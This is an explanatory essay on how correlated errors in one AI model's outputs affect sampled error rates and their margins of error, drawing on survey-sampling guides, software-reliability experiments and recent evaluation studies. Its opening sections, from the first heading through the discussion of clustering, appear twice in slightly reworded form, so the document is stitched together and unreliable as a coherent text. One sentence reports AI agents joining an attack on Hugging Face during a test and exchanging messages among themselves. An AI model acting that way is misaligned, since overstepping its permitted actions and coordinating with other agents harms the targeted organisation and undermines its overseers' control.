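# Correlated errors in the outputs of one AI model, and what they do to sampled error rates

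## What does checking a sample of a model's outputs tell you?

Organisations use AI models to produce thousands of summaries, classifications or replies a month, more than anyone can read. To estimate how often the model is wrong, someone checks a sample of its outputs and reports the share with errors, usually with a margin of error. The usual margin treats each checked output as independent evidence. But all of a model's outputs come from the same weights (the numbers set by training) and the same training data, and often from the same prompt, so its mistakes tend to cluster on certain kinds of input. The usual margin may therefore be right or much too small, depending on how the reviewer picked the sample.

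Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs in 200 batches of 50. Each batch contains one type of input, such as handwritten forms or letters in Dutch, and the model tends to succeed or fail alike on inputs of the same type. There are 20 equally common types, so each fills ten batches. An output fails with probability 1% for 18 of the types and 41% for the other two. The two hard types account for about 410 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the other 18 account for about 90 errors in 9,000. That makes about 500 errors overall, a rate of 5%, and more than four fifths of them come from a tenth of the outputs.

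The reviewer knows none of this. She has time to check 200 outputs and wants to say how often the model was wrong.

### Wrong by what standard, and among which outputs?

An error rate is the share of outputs in a stated population that are wrong by a stated standard. Changing either the population or the standard can change the rate. In a study reported by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from the AI assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy issue in 20%. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* puts the share with any problem at 81%. The error rate for the same set of answers is therefore 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on what counts as an error, and no statistical method can settle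 which standard to use.

The target population is the set of outputs that the reviewer wants her estimate to describe. Statistics Canada's guide *Selection of a sample* lists what its definition needs, including the nature of the units and the period they cover. The guide also distinguishes the target population from the survey population, which is the part the survey can reach. Results hold only for the survey population, so users of the figures need to know how the two differ.

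The reviewer's most important choice is whether to estimate the error rate for last month's outputs or for all the model's future work, since the two estimates need different error bars. NIST's *New Report*, a summary that the US standards agency published in 2026, makes the same distinction for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers test models. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars because the set is only a selection from that population. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a reviewer who checked all 10,000 outputs without mistakes would know last month's error rate exactly but could still be unsure about next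 month's.

Until further notice her target is last month's 10,000 outputs.

### The luck of the draw

The most basic way to choose 200 of them is a simple random sample, in which every output has the same chance of being picked. According to Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling*, the only information this requires is a complete list of the population. She numbers the outputs from 1 to 10,000 and has a computer pick 200 different numbers at random.

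On average, ten of the 200 outputs will be wrong, which gives the correct rate of 5%. But a particular sample may contain six or 14 wrong outputs, and she would then report 3% or 7%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results of language models, starts from the premise that a score is a noisy estimate of a population quantity and should not be treated as the quantity itself.

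An error rate estimated from a sample can be off because of bias or variance, which are both defined by imagining the whole draw repeated many times. Bias is the difference between the average of the sampled rates and the true rate. Variance is the average squared distance of the sampled rates from their own average, so it measures how much they scatter. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* equates precision with variance and treats accuracy as a separate requirement, which is sensible because an estimate can be very precise and still wrong.

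The square root of the variance is the standard error. When there is no bias, it is the typical distance between a sampled rate and the true rate, from the luck of the draw. For a share it takes one line to work out. Score each checked output 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. With a true error rate *p*, a single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The result is the binomial standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting beside scores of this right-or-wrong kind:

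SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points.

She would have to check four times as many outputs to halve the standard error. The size of the population barely affects it. The formula is exact only when the same output can be drawn twice. Correcting for the fact that it can't lowers the standard error from 1.54 to 1.53 points, and with ten million outputs instead of 10,000 the correction would be negligible.

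Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives the 95% interval as the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. If the reviewer finds ten errors, her interval runs from 2% to 8%. Over many repeated draws, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate.

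The interval's coverage is only approximate because the reviewer doesn't know *p* and has to put her own sampled rate into the formula. A sample with unusually few errors therefore gives her both a low rate and a narrow interval. If she finds five errors, her rate is 2.5% and her interval runs from 0.3% to 4.7%, which misses the true rate. Adding up the binomial probabilities of all the samples whose intervals miss shows that the interval fails about seven times in 100 instead of five. This is a mild case of a problem described by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Position*, who found that intervals of this kind are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem would arise even if every output had the same probability of failing, so it isn't caused by errors clustering on certain inputs.

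Checking more outputs does not remove bias. Suppose the log she samples from leaves out one of the two hard types. The other 19 types have an average error rate of 3.1%, so estimates from samples of 200 will scatter around 3.1% instead of the true 5%. Estimates from samples of 5,000 will scatter more tightly around 3.1%, with intervals narrow enough to exclude 5%. Every calculation here assumes that the model's errors do not depend on whether anyone will check the output.

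### Two outputs from one batch

Dividing the variance by *n* was valid only because the scores were independent, meaning that finding one checked output to be wrong doesn't change the probability that the next is wrong. This is almost exactly true in the simple random sample. After the reviewer finds one wrong output, 499 of the remaining 9,999 are wrong, so the probability that the next is wrong falls only from 5% to 4.99%. The model's errors are still unevenly spread across batches, but she makes her second draw from all the batches, whichever one the first came from.

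Suppose she now picks a batch at random and checks two outputs from it. The first has a 5% chance of being wrong, as before. If it is wrong, how likely is the second to be wrong too?

One batch in ten is of a hard type, and in such a batch the first output is wrong 41% of the time. This route produces a wrong first output with probability 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.041, out of 0.05 altogether. So if the first output is wrong, the batch is of a hard type with probability 0.041/0.05 = 82%. The second output is then wrong with probability

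0.82 × 0.41 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.34.

The chance that the second output is wrong has risen from 5% to 34%. A correct first output would have lowered it to about 3.5%. In effect, the reviewer learns most of what she can about which kind of batch she has from the first check. The second check partly repeats that information, so she overstates her evidence if she counts the two as independent.

The two outputs can be alike without one influencing the other. The model may have produced them in separate sessions with no shared memory. The reviewer sampled them together, and they are alike because they share an input type.

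### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who worry about a sampled error rate may say that the model's errors differ by input type, that the reviewer drew outputs in clusters, or that the checker is unreliable. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

Differences in error rate between input types do not by themselves make the binomial standard error wrong. The reviewer's simple random sample gives a standard error of 1.5 points even though two types produce most of the errors, because the 0.0475 in the formula already includes the variation between easy and hard types. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) make a similar argument in economics. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, they argue that the need for wider error bars depends on how the sample was drawn, and they reject the common view that similar outcomes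 within groups are reason enough. They simulated ten million units in 100 groups, with a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the rest, and then drew 1% of the units completely at random. The standard adjustment for groups raised the standard error of the estimated average effect from 0.004 to 0.100. Over 10,000 repeated draws, the unadjusted intervals were accurate and the adjusted ones were far too wide.

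I find no reason in their argument to treat AI outputs differently, but they say adjustment is justified when the population contains groups that the sample does not. If the reviewer wanted to estimate the error rate for all future work, next year's inputs might include types that last month's did not, and last month's 20 types would be only a sample of the types that could occur. The error bars from a simple random sample of last month's outputs would still be fine for last month but too narrow for future work.

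## What does checking a sample of a model's outputs tell you?

Organisations give AI models more work than anyone can read, such as thousands of summaries, classifications or replies a month. To estimate how often a model is wrong, someone checks a sample of its outputs and reports the share with errors, usually with a margin of error. That margin is usually calculated as if each checked output were independent evidence. But all of a model's outputs come from the same weights (the numbers set in training) and the same training data, and often from the same prompt, so its mistakes tend to cluster on certain kinds of input. The usual margin may therefore be right or much too small, depending on how the reviewer picked the sample.

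In an invented example, a model produced 10,000 outputs last month in 200 batches of 50. Each batch holds a single input type, which is a kind of request or case, such as handwritten forms or letters in Dutch, on which the model tends to succeed or fail alike. There are 20 equally common types, so each fills ten batches. The probability that an output fails is 1% for 18 of the types and 41% for the other two. Those two hard types account for 1,000 outputs and about 410 errors, while the remaining 9,000 outputs contain about 90 errors. The total is about 500 errors, or 5% of outputs, and more than four fifths of them are in a tenth of the outputs.

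The reviewer knows none of this. She has time to check 200 outputs and wants to say how often the model was wrong.

### Wrong by what standard, and among which outputs?

An error rate is the share of outputs in a stated population that are wrong by a stated standard. The choice of standard can change the rate several-fold, and no statistical method can determine which standard to use. In a study reported by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and major accuracy issues in 20%. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* puts the share with any problem at 81%.

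The target population is the set of outputs the reviewer wants her estimate to describe. Statistics Canada's *Selection of a sample* lists what a definition of this population needs, including the nature of the units and the period they cover. The guide separates the target population from the survey population, which is the part the survey can reach. Results hold only for the survey population, and users need to know how the two differ.

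The reviewer's most important choice is whether to estimate the error rate for last month's outputs or for all the model's future work. The two need different error bars. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers test models. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the set and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the questions in the set are only a selection from that universe. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a reviewer who correctly checked all 10,000 of last month's outputs would know that month's error rate exactly but could still be unsure about next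 month's.

Suppose for now that her target is last month's 10,000 outputs.

### The luck of the draw

The most basic way to choose 200 of them is a simple random sample, in which she draws outputs one by one and each has the same chance of being picked. Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling* explains that this requires a complete list of the population but no other information about it. She numbers the outputs from 1 to 10,000 and has a computer pick 200 different numbers at random.

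On average ten of the 200 will be wrong, which gives the correct rate of 5%. But a particular sample may contain six or 14 wrong outputs, and she would then report 3% or 7%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results of language models, starts from the premise that a score is only a noisy estimate of a quantity in a population.

Bias and variance describe two ways a sampled error rate can be wrong, and both are defined over many repetitions of the whole draw. Bias is the gap between the average of the sampled rates and the true rate. Variance is the average squared distance of the sampled rates from their own average, so it measures how much they scatter. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* equates precision with low variance and treats accuracy as a separate requirement, which is sensible because an estimate can be very precise and still wrong.

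The square root of the variance is the standard error. When there is no bias, it is the typical distance between a sampled rate and the true rate, from the luck of the draw. For a share it takes one line to work out. Score each checked output 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. With a true error rate *p*, a single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The result is the binomial standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives as the special case for right-or-wrong scores:

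SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95/200) ≈ 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points.

She would have to check four times as many outputs to halve the standard error. The population size hardly affects it. The formula is strictly for sampling in which the same output can be drawn twice. Her sample can't contain repeats, and correcting for that lowers the standard error from 1.54 to 1.53 points. With ten million outputs instead of 10,000, the correction would be negligible.

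Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calculates the 95% interval as the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. If the reviewer finds ten errors, her interval runs from 2% to 8%. The 95% means that if she repeated the draw many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals should contain the true rate.

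In practice, somewhat fewer than 95% of these intervals contain the true error rate, *p*. The reviewer doesn't know *p*, so she uses her sampled rate in the formula, and a sample with unusually few errors gives her both a low rate and a narrow interval. If she finds five errors, her rate is 2.5% and her interval runs from 0.3% to 4.7%, which misses *p*. Adding up the binomial probabilities of all the samples whose intervals miss *p* gives a failure rate of about 7% instead of 5%. This is a mild case of a problem that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe in *Position*. They show that intervals of this kind are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem would arise even if errors didn't cluster on certain inputs and every output were equally likely to be wrong.

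Checking more outputs does not remove bias. If the log she draws from leaves out one of the two hard types, her samples will come only from the other 19, which have an average error rate of 3.1%. The error rates in samples of 200 will scatter around 3.1%. Those in samples of 5,000 will scatter around it more tightly, and a sample of that size will give a narrow interval that excludes the true 5%. The arithmetic also assumes throughout that the model's errors do not depend on whether anyone will check the output.

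### Two outputs from one batch

Dividing the variance by *n* was valid only because the scores were independent, meaning that finding one wrong output doesn't change the probability that the next is wrong. This is almost exactly true of the simple random sample. Once the reviewer has found one wrong output, 499 of the remaining 9,999 are wrong, so the probability that the next is wrong is 4.99% instead of 5%. The model's errors are still unevenly spread across batches, but the reviewer's second draw is from all the batches, whichever one the first output came from.

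Now suppose she picks a batch at random and checks two outputs from it. The first still has a 5% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, how likely is the second to be wrong too?

One batch in ten is of a hard type, and in such a batch the first output is wrong 41% of the time. Hard batches therefore produce a wrong first output with probability 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.041, out of 0.05 altogether. So if the first output is wrong, the batch is of a hard type with probability 0.041/0.05 = 82%. The second output is then wrong with probability

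0.82 × 0.41 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.34.

Finding an error in the first output raises the chance of an error in the second from 5% to 34%, while finding the first output correct lowers it to about 3.5%. The second check partly repeats what the first revealed about the batch, so treating the two as independent overstates the evidence.

Two outputs can be alike without one influencing the other. The model may have produced them in separate sessions, with no memory of the first when it wrote the second. They are alike because they share an input type, and the reviewer sampled them together.

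### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who distrust a sampled error rate may suspect that the model's errors differ by input type, that the reviewer drew outputs in clusters, or that the checker is unreliable. Each problem can occur without the others and needs a different remedy.

Differences in error rate between input types do not by themselves make the binomial standard error wrong. The reviewer's simple random sample has a standard error of 1.5 points even though two types produce most of the errors, because the 0.0475 in the formula already includes all the variation between easy and hard types. The economists Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, object to the common view that error bars should be widened whenever outcomes within groups are alike. They argue that therule depends on how the sample was drawn. They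 simulated ten million units in 100 groups, with a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the rest, and then drew 1% of the units completely at random. The standard adjustment for groups raised the standard error of the estimated average effect from 0.004 to 0.100. Over 10,000 repeated draws, the unadjusted intervals were accurate and the adjusted ones were far too wide.

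Their argument also applies to AI outputs, with one condition. In a sampling problem like the reviewer's, they would adjust the error bars when the population contains groups that the sample does not. If she wanted to estimate the error rate on all future work, next year's inputs might include types that last month's did not, and last month's 20 types would be only a sample of the possible types. Error bars that were right for last month would then be too narrow.

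Clustering results from how the reviewer draws the outputs. A cluster is a set of outputs that she draws together, such as one batch, one document or repeated runs of one input. Opening four whole batches is quicker than searching a log for 200 scattered outputs, but every pair within a batch is then alike in the way just calculated. Anthropic makes the same point about reading tests, where several questions on one passage yield less information than the same number on different passages. In Miller's data, allowing for this tripled one standard error. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small model on 100 maths problems. The model's score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems were variants of ten templates, and 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering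 multiplies the variance.

A sample can contain clusters even when no one chose them for convenience. The German broadcaster DW reports that the organisations in the broadcasters' study put common news questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", to all four assistants. The binomial formula gives the 45% a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but this is valid only if the 3,000 answers are independent, and several answers to the same question may well not be.

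A stratum, by contrast, is a part of the population that the reviewer defines before checking, and she always draws a set number of outputs from it. If she knew the input types, she could use them as strata and take ten outputs from each of the 20, so that her sample would include every type.

Mistakes by the checker can distort a sampled error rate, whatever the model and however the sample is drawn. A checker who misses one wrong output in five, and never faults a correct one, will report about 4% on average when the true rate is 5%. Simple random sampling does not reduce this bias. Sometimes errors are so hard to identify that researchers decline to give a rate. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares models that write discharge instructions for hospital patients. It does not estimate how common errors were, because the researchers found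 possible errors hard to label reliably. Instead, it presents individual cases of omission and hallucination. The researchers chose these cases for their bearing on patient safety, so they could not have computed an error rate from them even with a flawless checker.

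## Why do one model's errors gather on certain types of input?

Real models don't come with a list of input types like the one in the invented example, so it helps to start with a single input and work up to types.

### A failure probability for every input

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. θ(*x*) denotes the probability that the output on input *x* is wrong, given fixed weights, prompt and settings. It ranges from 0 for inputs that never produce an error to 1 for inputs that always do. The expected error rate is the average of θ(*x*) over the target population.

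In the example θ(*x*) is 0.41 for a tenth of the inputs and 0.01 for the others, which averages to 0.05. Now pick an input at random and run it twice. Both runs fail with probability θ(*x*)², so over all inputs the chance of a double failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = 0.0025 + 0.0144 = 0.0169,

where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. If all inputs were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the chance would be 0.0025. The variation in θ makes a double failure nearly seven times as likely. Dividing 0.0169 by 0.05 gives the chance that the second run fails if the first did, which is 34%.

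That matches the 34% for two different outputs from one batch only because all inputs of a type have the same θ in this example. Whether two different inputs tend to fail together depends on the covariance of their failure probabilities, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. If someone shuffled the 10,000 inputs among the batches at random, θ would vary as much as before, and a second run of a failed input would still fail 34% of the time. But two different inputs from one batch would be no more alike than any other two, so when one failed, the other would fail only about 5% of the time. Errors therefore cluster by type only if θ varies and is similar for similar inputs.

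This approach comes from 1980s research on software reliability. Engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens to this scheme when the programs fail on the same inputs. Their analysis centres on an "intensity" function, which describes how prone programmers are to mistakes that make their programs fail together. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, credits them with the first major breakthrough in modelling this kind of diversity and identifies the key idea as variation in difficulty from one input to another. Their function averages over programs that different people might write, while θ(*x*) averages over repeated runs of one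 model, but the algebra is the same.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The voting scheme relied on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that a common test would not filter out common faults.

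Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight of the programs failed together.

That would be very unlikely if the programs failed independently. Even if each of the 27 failed on 1% of inputs, which is a pessimistic assumption, the chance that eight or more would fail on the same input at least once in a million inputs would be about one in 5,000. In a conclusion quoted by the newsletter editor Jack Ganssle, the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem that the students programmed. Supporters of the voting scheme criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of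 the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Knight and Leveson favoured the explanation that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone. Their 27 programmers were not supposed to talk to each other and still made overlapping errors, so we should expect the same from thousands of outputs from one set of weights.

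### What the outputs have in common

A trained model applies the same weights to every input. It turns similar inputs into similar internal lists of numbers, which lead to similar output probabilities. If the model handles one letter written in Dutch badly, it will probably handle the next one badly too. Errors gather on inputs that are similar in the model's internal calculations, and these groups may not match the categories a person would choose.

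A flaw in the weights can also act many times within a single output. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, trace some errors to attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens (words or parts of words) before it produces the next. They assume that the weights used in this step are slightly off and that the resulting errors build up over a long task. They tested this on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. If every token had an independent chance *r* of being wrong, an output of *l* tokens would be entirely right with probability (1 − *r*)^*l*. That formula fitted the data badly, while their own fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one.

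This is only indirect evidence about clustering. A version of the formula in which errors build up as if uncorrelated fitted about as well, and Raju and Netrapalli preferred the correlated version because its parameters were easier to interpret. They also studied errors within one output, whereas the reviewer wants to know whether an error in one output makes an error in the next more likely.

Models tend to fail where their training data are thin. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a model fresh from its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once is a good guide to the share never seen, and a model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. Later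 training can reduce these errors by teaching the model to admit that it doesn't know. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays of little-known people are therefore one type of input on which errors gather. Wrong training data can have the same effect as missing data, since a model may repeat a mistake that appeared often in its training data.

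**Prompts and documents.** A shared prompt can spoil many outputs at once. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *The Hot Mess of AI* when they tested models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Their prompt began with sample questions and answers that included no reasoning. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models imitated the samples, often left out the reasoning and did worse. The Qwen3 models, which had been trained to reason before answering, did not have this problem. Many systems also fetch documents and add them to the prompt. If a company's system fetched an out-of-date price list for every question about prices, those answers would tend to be wrong together, while its other answers would be fine.

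A flaw that harms every output equally raises the error rate but doesn't make errors cluster. A bad prompt causes clustering only if it does more damage on some inputs than on others, or if the population mixes outputs from several prompts.

Faults in the computers that run a model can make its responses worse even when nobody has changed its weights or prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that degraded some responses from its Claude models in August and early September that year. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests on 5 August, and a later change in how Anthropic spread the traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least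 one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages then tended to go to the same server.

These figures are shares of misrouted requests, not error rates, because a misrouted request could still get a good answer. But they show that the probability of failure can depend on the hour and the user as well as the input. Errors may therefore cluster in outputs from the same afternoon, or for the same customer, even if the inputs have nothing in common.

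In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that August that the agents had also exchanged messages, so their shared weights can't fully explain why they acted alike.

### Do real failures form groups?

The direct way to estimate θ(*x*) is to run an input several times and count the failures. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, gave 607 new maths problems to five models, with five attempts at each problem. GPT-5 failed on 42% of its attempts and GPT-4.1 on 86%. Failures were more common on longer problems. In a statistical model fitted to the results, doubling a problem's word count was associated with a failure rate about eight percentage points higher.

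Length explains only a modest part of the variation, and the researchers don't claim that it causes the failures. They also dropped or revised problems that did not defeat two strong models, so the failure rates can't be applied to everyday work. Still, anyone can count the words before running the model, and the count predicts part of θ(*x*).

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on types of input in *EvalTree*. They had a language model describe the skill that each question in a benchmark tests, then used an algorithm to group similar descriptions into a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones. On MATH, a benchmark of maths problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. They built the tree without using GPT-4o mini's results, so the gap can't have come from grouping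 its failures together.

This pattern could partly be luck, because anyone who looks through many groups for the worst ones will find some that did badly by chance. Zeng and colleagues used a binomial test to check whether each group they visited scored too low for chance to explain, but they did not correct for the number of tests. Their result is convincing because they also checked it on questions that had played no part in finding the weak groups. They placed each new question in the group that it fitted best, and the models generally scored below the chosen threshold on questions placed in weak groups. This was also true when the new questions came from a different maths benchmark or a different collection of conversations.

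In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped tasks by which models failed on them. The study began with 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model failed. An algorithm grouped tasks with similar results across 18 models, giving a little weight to the meaning of the text, and found 25 groups. About 87% of the groups contained tasks from more than one benchmark, including some that combined science questions with maths problems.

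But the groups are barely separated. The usual measure of separation is the silhouette score, which compares each item's distance from the members of its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight groups far from each other, 0 means items lie on the border between groups, and a negative score means they are closer to another group than to their own. Saban reports 0.119. Another setting reached 0.28, with 14 groups, but it left 24% of the tasks ungrouped, compared with 3% for the setting that scored 0.119.

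To see whether chance could produce such a score, Saban shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times. The shuffled data scored −0.085 on average, and no shuffle matched the real data. I think this test is too easy to pass, because the algorithm had fitted the groups to the real results and the shuffled data were scored on those same groups. A fairer test would have rerun the algorithm after each shuffle, since it can find groups in noise too. Also, 55% of the results were missing, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average, which may make tasks from the same benchmark look more alike than they are.

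*FailureScope* also can't show how any one model's errors cluster, because its groups depend on the pattern across models. It is closer to the experiment with 27 programs. The weak separation still suggests that the sharp line between easy and hard types in the invented example may be unrealistic, and that failure probability could change gradually from one kind of input to another.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the failures of one model at a time. In this system, a second model writes new questions with answers that it can verify, either on fresh topics or as variants of an earlier question, for example with a name swapped. The system then groups failures in which both the question and the mistake are similar. For four of the 12 models tested, the researchers report 10 to 19 groups each, with an average of 11 to 14 failures per group. In a comparison of five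 models, the noise rate, which reflects failures that the algorithm could not place in a group, ranged from 32% to 51%.

These groups are partly a product of the search, which writes questions close to known failures, so their number and size are little guide to ordinary use. The change in failure rate with search depth is more informative. On four of the five benchmarks that supplied the starting questions, the models failed more often as the search went deeper. The search favours branches that have already produced failures, so we would expect this increase if inputs near a failure tend to fail too.

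### Errors that change from run to run

The main counterevidence comes from Hägele and colleagues, who asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They ran each question at least 30 times, on tests that included science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice knowledge tests, they also varied the sample questions in the prompt, using ten different sets with three runs for each.

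They split a model's error on a question into squared bias and variance. Both terms describe the model's answers over repeated runs of one question, not how a reviewer draws her sample. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

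For results that are simply right or wrong, this measure has a close link to θ. The paper scores programming tasks by whether the model's code passes each of a set of automatic checks. A check that fails with probability θ contributes an error of θ, which splits into a squared bias of θ² and a variance of θ(1 − θ). If all checks count equally, the error-incoherence over the whole set is

1 − E[θ²]/E[θ].

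The fraction E[θ²]/E[θ] is the chance that a second run fails on an input where the first failed, as calculated earlier. High error-incoherence therefore means that errors cluster weakly on individual inputs. In the invented example, error-incoherence would be 1 − 0.34, or 66%.

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. This could be partly because harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question were much less consistent in their errors than shorter runs, although accuracy was about the same. Larger models were not reliably more consistent in their errors. Within the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions became less consistent, though the second trend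 was noisy.

A reviewer who checks several runs of the same input can therefore expect them to vary more when the input needs long reasoning than when it needs little. For an input that needs long reasoning, one failure is weaker evidence that the next run will fail too.

When θ differs among the inputs of a type, results from two different inputs of that type are less alike, on average, than results from two runs of the same input. For right-or-wrong results, an error-incoherence of 95% would mean that a second run of a failed input fails only 5% of the time. After one error, a different input of the same type would then fail at most 5% of the time on average, however the types were defined.

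But errors can vary from run to run and still gather on certain types of input. In the invented example, which has an error-incoherence of 66%, an input of a hard type that fails on one run will succeed on the next 59% of the time. Inputs of that type still fail 41 times as often as inputs of the easy types. The paper's results include a milder case, in which the models were less accurate on questions that made them reason for longer, even though their failures on those questions varied from run to run.

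On multiple-choice questions, the measure also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as inconsistency. If a model is wrong every time but spreads its answers evenly over three wrong options, its error-incoherence under the Brier score, one of the measures in the paper, would be a third, even though θ is 1. The three wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 are inconsistent in the same sense, though a reviewer who only marks answers right or wrong would record the same result for all three.

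The models in this study were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all more than a year old by October 2026. Newer models may be more or less consistent. The same caution applies to *EvalTree*, which used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and to much of *ProbeLLM*. The general reasons for clustering would still apply to a newer model, but different types of input could be hard for it.

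### Are people any different?

Human workers make systematic errors too. Someone who misunderstands a clause in a standard contract will probably misread it in every contract that contains it. Hiring more people doesn't fully solve the problem, as the experiment with 27 programs showed. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the task were hardest.

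None of these studies gave people and a model the same inputs, so we can't use them to compare whose errors cluster more. If a manager assigns 10,000 cases at random to 20 people, however, the probability of failure on each case is the average of the 20 people's probabilities. Cases that are hard for everyone stay hard, but a misunderstanding that only one person has affects only about a twentieth of the work. If a single model handles all 10,000 cases, its particular weaknesses affect every case where they apply. The difference is smaller when the instructions are wrong, because people who follow the same faulty manual will make the same mistakes, much as a model does with a faulty prompt.

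## When does clustering make a sampled error rate less certain?

Suppose the reviewer saves time by picking four of the 200 batches at random and checking all 50 outputs in each. Every output still has the same chance of being checked, so her sampled error rate is right on average, but the rate from any one sample will usually be off by several percentage points.

Twenty of the 200 batches are of a hard type. In about 65% of draws, she picks none of them and finds an error rate near 1%. In about 30%, she picks one and finds a rate near 11%. In the remaining 5%, she picks two or more and finds a rate of around 21% or higher. If she puts any of these rates into the binomial formula, she gets a narrow interval around the wrong number. Her 95% interval contains the true rate of 5% in only about 4% of draws.

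### Counting the pairs

To find the right standard error, suppose she draws *k* clusters and checks *m* outputs in each, for a total of *n* = *km* outputs. Each wrong output scores 1 and each right one scores 0. Her sampled rate is the sum of the scores divided by *n*, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by *n*².

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between all pairs. For two right-or-wrong scores, the covariance is the probability that both outputs are wrong minus *p*², the probability of both being wrong if they were independent.

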